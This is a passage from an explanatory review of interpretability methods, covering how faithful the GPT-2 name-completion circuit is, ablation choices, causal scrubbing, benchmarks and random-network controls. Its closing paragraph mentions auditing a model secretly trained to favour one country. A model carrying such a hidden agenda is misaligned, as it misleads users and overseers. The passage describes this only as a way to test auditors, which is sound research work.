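Path patching can show that a head affects the answer, but other experiments are needed to establish what the head does, as the labels in the table describe. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the activity at a name's position and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

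They tested the S-inhibition heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. These heads could be sending two signals: which name appears twice, and where that name first appeared. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the name was random but the position was right. When the name was right but the position pointed to Mary's place, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model preferred "John". With both signals reversed, it was −3.16. The heads seem to send both signals, and the position has more influence.

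The evidence is weaker for the heads earlier in the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate token heads, including a check of whether these heads copy information about position. They also didn't investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal, a different role from the one other researchers had found for induction heads. The patching results still show that these heads matter, even if their labels turn out to be wrong.

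### The original scores

When the team ran the circuit alone, its average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. That gives a faithfulness score of

3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

The MLP layers kept working normally throughout. Knocking out any one MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore rely on MLP computation that the explanation doesn't describe.

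In the completeness test, the circuit and the model performed similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. But a search for the sets that would make the two differ most found one that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. In the minimality test, removing any head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's score, provided that certain other heads had already been removed.

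When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They kept eight of these backup name movers in the circuit, using a threshold they call arbitrary. They suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. This was closer than the full circuit of 26 heads, so a reader judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler one. The simpler circuit did much worse than the full one when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but the two did about equally badly under the hardest test, which searched for sets of heads to remove.

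### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Any such score also depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used the average over reference sentences, which is called mean ablation. Zero ablation uses zeros, and resample ablation uses the activity from one other sentence, such as the partner.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a proposed circuit leaves out one head. This head's output, a, signals that a name should come next, and the circuit needs a certain amount of this signal to work fully:

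logit difference = 1 + 2 × (the smaller of a and 1.5)

On the original sentence, a is 2, so the full model scores 4. On half of the reference sentences, a is 0.5, and on the other half it is 2.5.

| Ablation | Value of a | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Mean | 1.5 | 4 | 100% |
| Resample | 0.5 or 2.5 | 2 or 4, average 3 | 75% |

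The circuit is the same in every row. Zero ablation removes the signal that a name comes next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that produce this signal. Mean ablation preserves whatever the reference sentences have in common, including this signal, so the circuit only has to distinguish between the names. Resampling also preserves these shared features, but adds details specific to one sentence.

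### Edge attribution patching

Path patching is slow if researchers want to test every connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output, and larger models have around a million. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. For an edge from part u to part v, the estimate is

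score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original sentence and z′ᵤ is its output on the partner. L is the logit difference, xᵥ is the input to v, and the gradient ∂L/∂xᵥ is how fast L changes as xᵥ changes. If the output of u changes by (−2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.9, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.9.

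The estimate assumes the effect is linear, and it can fail badly when it isn't. In the example of the missing head, a is 2 on the original sentence, and small changes around 2 have no effect because the circuit needs only 1.5. The gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. But replacing a with 0.5 lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2. A later version, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the two sentences. In this example it would recover the full drop of 2, given enough points.

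### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether an explanation is right about what each part of the model does, as well as which parts matter. The researcher first states what information each part's output should depend on, then replaces that output with the same part's output on another sentence that agrees on that information but may differ in everything else. The researcher does the same for the inputs to each part, back to the start of the model. Anything that should be irrelevant under the explanation comes from a random sentence. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

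The experiment on the S-inhibition heads resembles one step of this procedure. A researcher could test the claim that these heads send only a position by replacing their outputs with outputs from a sentence with the same positions but different names. The logit difference would fall from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of 31%, so the explanation would be incomplete. An explanation that also included the repeated name would pass this step.

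Causal scrubbing can take a lot of computing time because its strict form treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call it rigorous but often intractable, and they leave it out of their experiments. Passing also means little if the explanation is vague. If every part is supposed to depend on the whole sentence, the only permitted replacement is the same sentence, so the test changes nothing.

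### How stable is the 87%?

Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination of ablation choices. They then re-scored the name circuit, changing one choice at a time.

Replacing individual edges rather than whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ablating at every word, rather than only at the words outside the explanation, also lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues had computed their averages from about seven reference sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more.

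Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular words, so Miller and colleagues think that testing exactly those edges at those words best matches the explanation. The median score on this test was well over 100%. The circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so on balance the parts outside it shifted the output towards the wrong name.

The score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage, or calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 4.5 / 5 = 90%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages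 first.

The scores also vary widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. So the circuit doesn't match the model on many sentences.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. This makes scores hard to compare across papers, but researchers can base the choice on the question they are asking. Mean ablation is suitable for studying how the model picks "Mary" over "John", given that a name comes next, while zero ablation is suitable if the question includes how the model knows that a name comes next. These results also don't affect the direct evidence on individual heads, including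 the test that name movers copy names.

### Testing the circuit as a hypothesis

A score of 87% has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests with a clear pass or fail:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often, within 40% to 60% of sentences.
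- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the score more than removing a useless edge does. The researchers make useless edges by adding random paths to the circuit.

The name circuit failed all three tests. Circuits that other researchers had built into tiny models by hand passed them, so the tests aren't impossible. But the equivalence test can reject a nearly perfect circuit. If a circuit's logit difference were 1% below the model's on every sentence, the circuit would fail because it never outscored the model.

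Shi and colleagues therefore added a more forgiving comparison with random circuits. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Its faithfulness doesn't come from its size, because even a much larger random set of edges usually leaves out something important.

They also found that they could remove about 20% of the name circuit's edges without much effect on faithfulness. Faithfulness didn't change smoothly as they removed more edges, and they cite heads like the negative name movers as an example of why. This result doesn't contradict the original minimality check, which tested heads rather than edges and in which the researchers could choose which other heads to remove first.

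Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when they replaced the knocked-out activity with activity from partner sentences. This did not happen with zero ablation, which sets the activity to zero. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement activity comes from partner sentences.

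### A benchmark for search methods

By 2025, researchers had many automatic methods for finding circuits and no agreed way of comparing them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four tasks, one of them name completion. They generated 40,000 name sentences and kept some for a private test with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Their faithfulness score measures performance from a baseline:

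f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. If Wang and colleagues' circuit scores 3.10, the model scores 3.56 and the baseline is 0, f is 87%. With a baseline of 1, f would be 2.10 / 2.56, or 82%.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do well, and others wanted every part that affects the behaviour, including parts that make it worse. The benchmark has a metric for each purpose, and both metrics use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The first, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The second, CMD, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best. If leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit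 raises f to 1.2, the extra 0.2 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

Using many sizes prevents a researcher from picking the one that looks best. But circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the range of sizes, so the small circuits that people could read have little influence on either metric.

Attribution methods, such as edge attribution patching, and methods that learn which parts to keep did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open competition on the benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. On a second track of the benchmark, which tests whether methods can locate a concept in a model's activations, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

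The benchmark can show that one method finds more influential parts of the model than another, but it doesn't test explanations of what those parts do. A high score would therefore not be evidence that a head is a name mover.

### When the sentence changes

The private test uses new names and objects, but a general explanation should also hold for sentences with a different structure. The name circuits described earlier from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* scored poorly on new sentence types, but they were found with edge attribution patching. The May 2026 study also tested circuits from two search methods that gave better results.

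A circuit fails to transfer to a new type if it scores lower there than the circuit found on that type, by more than chance would explain. The researchers estimated chance variation by repeatedly resampling each test set and recording how much the score changed. They compared 136 pairs of types across four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. For names in GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in both directions in none of the seven pairs, in one direction in six, and in neither in one.

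The table compares two-person sentences with three other types. One adds a third person, another adds a filler sentence, and the last replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Each cell gives the score of the transferred circuit, followed by the score of the circuit found on the test type. All circuits keep 5% of the model's edges.

| Circuit found on → tested on | EAP-IG | Patching each edge |
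|---|---|---|
| Two people → letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| Letters → two people | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| Two people → filler | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| Filler → two people | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Two people → three people | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 1.06 |
| Three people → two people | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.94 |

The letters give the best evidence of a different mechanism. With both search methods, circuits fail to transfer in either direction, and difficulty can't explain the drop because GPT-2 answers 99.8% of the letter sentences correctly. The two circuits also overlap less than circuits found on two halves of the same data. They share 30% of the edges found in at least one of them, compared with 58% for the two halves and 2.6% for random sets.

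The other failures are less convincing. The circuit that EAP-IG finds on filler sentences does badly on plain ones, but the circuit that direct patching finds transfers perfectly. EAP-IG also sometimes missed good circuits. The circuit it found on sentences that name John first scored 0.89 on filler sentences, while the one it found on the filler sentences themselves scored only 0.56. A circuit may therefore fail on other sentences because the search was poor, even if the model processes them in the same way. GPT-2 also gets only 61% of the three-person sentences and 68% of the filler sentences right, so circuit scores on those may partly reflect the model's own errors.

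A circuit with high faithfulness can also combine separate mechanisms. The researchers mixed name sentences with a task in which GPT-2 continues a repeated sequence. A circuit found on either task alone did badly on the other, with the sequence circuit scoring −0.47 on names. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. About 39% of its edges appeared only in the name circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, and 27% in both.

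To avoid this, the researchers propose grouping sentences before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each sentence, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, and group sentences with similar sets. They then find a circuit for each group. On the GPT-2 mixture, this produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. The method also separated the sentence types in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in four of those pairs the new circuits clearly specialised in different types. But for pairs with partial or full transfer, it was not consistently better than random grouping, and the researchers treat its groups as hypotheses.

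### Checking a score as the tests come in

A researcher might test 100 sentences, check the average, and keep testing until it passes 90%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, since every check is another chance to be misled by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average at every sample size, so the researcher can check as often as they like and stop at any point.

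The simplest version allows some chance of error at each look and makes the total come to 5%. After n tests, the interval extends on each side of the average by

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 2,000 tests this is 0.070. A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It works like a gambler betting against a proposed average, with stakes that depend only on past results. If the proposed average is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The researcher can therefore rule out any proposed average for which the gambler has reached that amount. After 2,000 tests on the name task, these intervals extended about 0.005 on each side.

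Researchers may also want to run more tests on cases where an explanation seems to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results. If a type of test should make up 10% of the sample but the researcher makes it 40%, each result of that type gets a weight of one quarter. The weighted average then still describes the original mix of tests.

Asiaee applied the method to sets of heads in GPT-2 small by copying their activity on the original sentence into a run on the partner sentence. The score is the share of the logit difference that the copying restores. It averaged 0.972 for a set of 13 heads and 0.964 for three name movers. With the narrower intervals, establishing a score of at least 0.90 took 102 tests for the 13 heads and 110 for the three name movers.

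The high score for three heads doesn't show that they do the task on their own, because earlier parts of the model have already determined the name by the time the name movers act. Copying the name movers' output also copies that result. Restoring activity is therefore a much easier test for late heads than running a circuit alone. Asiaee also limits each score to between 0 and 1, so scores over 100%, like those Miller and colleagues found, would count as perfect.

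The guarantee covers only the population of tests that the researcher declares. In an experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when Asiaee swapped a tenth of its units on average, and 69% when he swapped half. Asiaee says that the method makes an estimate reliable but does not establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

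### What survives of the original claim

The best-supported claim is that a few late heads copy names into the output. The evidence comes from both patching and what these heads write, so it doesn't depend on any one way of ablating the rest of the model. The role of the S-inhibition heads is also well supported, because altering their signals changed the answer in the expected direction.

A test on new sentences supports the general idea that the model detects the repeated name. If it does, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and GPT-2 then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without finding a circuit.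 The test also doesn't show which heads detect the repetition.

The claim that the 26 heads form a complete circuit was in doubt from the start, because the original completeness search found large gaps. Shi and colleagues later showed that the circuit also contains unnecessary edges. The 87% is valid for one way of testing, but other reasonable ways give quite different figures. Given the results with letters, there is also no good reason to extend the explanation to every sentence with the same logic.

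For two-name sentences like the original ones, researchers have a good account of how GPT-2 small writes the correct name and avoids the repeated one. They know less about how it detects the repetition, and the account includes almost nothing about what the MLP layers contribute.

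## Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, they had bought the fish dead at a market an hour before the scan. An analysis method common at the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the task.

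In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon to show that running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false positives. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, about 130 voxels will look active by chance. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% then requires a threshold of 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004, for each voxel.

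Interpretability researchers can use an untrained network as a control. Its weights are random numbers, so it has the architecture of a language model but has learned nothing. If a method finds a convincing mechanism in such a network, then finding a similar one in a trained model is weak evidence that training produced it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example using a random version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Many components of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. As with the salmon, testing many components produces some correlations by chance, and correcting for multiple tests would remove them. But that correction doesn't always help. In a larger experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, yet at no layer could a statistical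 test distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, so a probe may be able to predict sentiment from a word like "awful" alone.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

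| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised | All weights, but each matrix keeps its trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the vectors for tokens keep their trained values |
| Control | The weights are trained, but a token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a large Llama model describe each feature from passages in which it was active. They showed the Llama model passages with some tokens highlighted and asked it to judge, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on the highlighted tokens. A good score means the description predicts where the feature is active.

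In the largest Pythia model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar in the two versions. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by other researchers that such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

The examples suggest why random networks score so well. One random version had a feature active on the word "small", and the step-0 version had one for "trainers". In these networks, a token has the same starting vector every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Scores fell sharply in the control, where tokens have no fixed vector.

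Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The trained models therefore seem to have more abstract features, but the standard scores don't measure abstraction. The researchers do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

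Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the trained language model unchanged. In some versions, they fixed the feature directions at random values or let them move only slightly from a random start. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers can use features to edit the model precisely, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. The rest of each autoencoder was still trained, but the editing result means that an intervention can succeed with features whose directions or activation patterns were mostly not learned.

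Good reconstruction is not much of a safeguard either. The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth type, which Heap and colleagues also used, recovered 43%.

### A causal method on random networks

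One might expect causal methods to do better than probes and autoencoder scores, which mostly measure association. In causal abstraction, one such method, a researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and output the other one", and matches each step to part of the network's activity. She then swaps the matched activity between two runs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm would.

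The weak point is matching the network's activity to the algorithm's steps, which usually relies on a trained map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some map will match any algorithm perfectly to any neural network if the map's complexity is unlimited. In experiments, the maps were nearly perfectly accurate even in randomly initialised networks, including on the indirect object task. They also worked on new data, so a held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

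Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test much harder to pass by accident. But the restriction is an assumption about how the network stores information, and researchers need some reason to believe it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

A method can find an explanation in a random network, which has no learned mechanism. A trained network can have so many explanations that the tests can't single one out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had learned XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

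Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to each neuron, for a total of about 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A search that started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, as in causal abstraction, yielded 159 successful mappings.

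One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of two inputs, A and B. To describe the neuron as a logical operation, a researcher has to decide what level of activity counts as "on".

| A | B | Neuron's activity | On if above 0.5 | On if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | On | On |

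The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower cut-off and "A and B" with the higher one. Both descriptions fit all the data, and each additional neuron like this multiplies the number of possible combinations.

This is the identification problem that Joshi and colleagues describe. Statisticians call it non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single out one answer. The XOR counts shouldn't be applied to language models, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a circuit that must handle thousands of sentences has far more chances to fail. But the problem does occur in language models. Hochman and colleagues, for example, found alternative sets of layers that could each retrieve the same fact in Llama and Qwen models.

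### How much circuits vary

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks, including name completion, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 resampled versions of each dataset by bootstrapping (drawing examples at random with repeats allowed), then used edge attribution patching and its variants to search for a circuit with each version.

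The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 15 have an overlap of 15 / 25 = 0.6. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
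| New examples from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The researchers interpret this as a sign that individual edges vary while the general mechanism is somewhat more stable. The order of the rows is odd, though, because two new datasets would normally differ about as much as two resamples of one dataset of the same size.

Some of the variation is in the model itself. When the researchers measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise.

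Changing the settings could matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the search on a task about comparing years produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, which limited their possible overlap to 0.36, but they shared only 3 edges. Both gave a different answer from the model on about 20% of inputs, so neither is preferable on error rate. On name completion, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or a single shared edge. That comparison means less because both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect such inaccurate circuits to overlap.

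Other search methods have similar problems. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a method called ACDC returned substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which it examined the heads within a layer.

Circuits can be stable across runs. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for whether a noun refers to something living overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs on different subsets of the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The animacy circuits would probably do well by this standard, although three runs are far fewer than 100.

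Instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more data or a better approximation might make the searches return the same circuit. Non-identifiability is also possible when the results are stable, since a search can return the same one of two equally good circuits every time.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes from the same French research unit as the variance study, responds by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A circuit is found using a sample of prompts and interventions, and another sample might give a different circuit, just as polling other voters would give a slightly different figure. Researchers should therefore report how much the circuit might vary between samples.

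To make this precise, the researcher specifies which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For an explanation e, the overall error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D( the model's answer to q, e's answer to q )

where D measures the gap between the two answers. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, a question might be what the model does on a given sentence, the allowed explanations are sets of attention heads, and D is the gap in logit difference. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them rather than whichever one the search happened to return.

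This makes it easier to tell different failures apart. If a circuit is wrong because the sample of prompts was small, more prompts would help. If every allowed circuit has a high L, the researcher needs another kind of explanation. If several circuits tie, more prompts of the same kind won't separate them, but a new kind of intervention might. A probe with a low L may still not support a claim about what the model uses, because L measured something else.

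Under the proposal, researchers would also report their uncertainty and test each explanation against explicit alternatives, such as a random network. Exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, is exempt, so researchers could have published the rabbit poem as a lead without a p-value. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their explanation, but readers would at least see the choice. Even if researchers judge methods by practical success, as Nanda and co-authors recommend, they still need to compare them with a random baseline, because it might do equally well on the task.

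### A random-network control for a circuit

The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* test only probes, but the same procedure would work for a circuit. Take the claim that a small circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names. The test needs a score that makes sense for a random network. A percentage of the logit difference won't do, because a random network has no real preference for either name and the researcher would be dividing by a number near zero. One alternative is

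T = 1 − d(circuit) / d(empty)

where d(circuit) is the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those of the circuit alone, and d(empty) is the same with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1, and one that is no better than nothing scores 0. The test would then go as follows:

1. Fix the search method, the size of the circuit, the type of ablation and the score before looking at any results.
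2. Search for a circuit in the trained model on half of the sentences, and calculate T on the other half.
3. Make B random networks with the same architecture, for example by giving GPT-2 small new random weights 20 times.
4. Repeat the whole search in each random network and calculate T there. Testing the trained model's circuit in the random networks would be too easy, because the search itself can produce false positives.
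5. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained model, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The table shows two invented results with B = 20.

| | Trained model's score | Average random score | Random networks scoring as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 4 | 5/21 = 0.24 |

Both circuits score 0.85, but for Circuit 2 the search does nearly as well in networks that have learned nothing, so its score is poor evidence of a learned mechanism. Circuit 2 might still be right, but the researcher would need other evidence. Circuit 1's pass shows that its score depends on training, but not that it is the only circuit that fits or that the labels on its heads are correct.

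The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the trained layers add anything to those vectors. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the training of that block matters.

A control also needs several random draws. As its control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from a trained model. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set moved the study's measure from 4% to 36%, but the measure averaged 8% over eight other sets. Shi and colleagues had already compared the name circuit with many random circuits, also inside a trained model, GPT-2. That comparison tests whether the circuit is special within GPT-2, but not whether the search would find an equally good one in an untrained network.

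Running 20 extra searches takes little compute with edge attribution patching. Attribution graphs would take much more to test this way, because each random network would need its own transcoder. Even for a small Gemma model, training 20 transcoders would take about 4,200 hours on one H100, based on Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for one. For methods that need no retraining, randomising one block or rotating the activations at the layer under study is a control that takes less compute.

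Some methods find few or no explanations in random networks, as they should. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in single dimensions of a model's activity. The search found none in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The study used only one random network per model, so another random Mistral could easily give a different figure.

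### Structure that random networks inherit

One objection is that random networks are not really dead fish, because text has structure and a random network passes much of it on. Heap and colleagues show how with a simple model. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists how active each concept is and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

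Wx = (WD)z

The same concepts are active by the same amounts, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder that recovers them from a random network has found real structure. But some of that structure may come from the architecture, since in the same researchers' toy experiments even unstructured noise became sparser after passing through a small random network.

The objection is a valid defence of the features, since the "small" feature does respond to "small". But the high scores are still not evidence of learned computation, because they are also high in a random model that has learned nothing. The relevant measure is how much the trained model improves on the random one.

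In a test on Pythia-160m, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the model's activations, scored by R², where 1 is perfect. Probes on the trained token vectors alone scored about 0.45, and still scored about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through random layers. Trained layers did only slightly better than random ones, although by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. Without the random baseline, a reader might credit the layers with geographic information that was mostly already in the token vectors.

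### Several true explanations

Another reply is that a network can have many correct explanations, just as "the car stopped because the driver braked" and "the car stopped because of friction" are both true. "This network computes XOR" and "this neuron adds its inputs" describe the same network at different levels, so they are not competing explanations.

This reply accounts for some of the 45,000 combinations. The "or" and "and" readings of the invented neuron are both rough versions of a better description, that the neuron adds A and B. And if a network has two working circuits, two papers may each correctly describe a different one.

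Explanations can't all be accepted as different perspectives when they imply different results for the same experiment. If circuit 1 alone produces a behaviour, removing it should stop the behaviour. If circuit 2 takes over instead, the explanation was wrong. This matters most when a developer wants to remove a dangerous behaviour and needs to know whether one change is enough.

### What interventions can rule out

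A further reply is that interventions on trained models can eliminate many bad explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this with a small example. The input is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

Now suppose the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, and the network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B implies 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the one that uses both. In a language model, however, researchers don't know in advance which parts to force, and a backup path may be active only in certain contexts.

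Interventions can also show that a circuit matters more than other sets of edges. In the study of animacy, removing the circuit's 20 most important edges did more damage than removing any of 100 other sampled sets of 20. The circuit is therefore unlikely to be a chance finding, though the test doesn't confirm what its edges do.

How well this reply works depends on how much freedom the researchers had. With an unrestricted map, interchange interventions succeed even in random networks. The partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues allowed edits about as precise as the trained ones, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the features are the model's own.

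The swap from Texas to California in Haiku is harder to dismiss, because a random network would almost never produce the one word the researchers expected. The researchers had some freedom to choose a strength that worked, but Birardi and Paulo allowed the same freedom when they tested random features in Gemma, and those features almost never produced the intended capital.

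## Tests where the right answer is known

Tests on random networks can show whether a method finds mechanisms that don't exist, but not whether it finds the ones that do. To test that, researchers need a network they already know something about from a source other than the method. When Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, there was no known answer to compare their conclusion with. If a team secretly trains a model to favour one country in policy discussions and then gives it to auditors, the team can compare the auditors' conclusion with what it trained the model to do.

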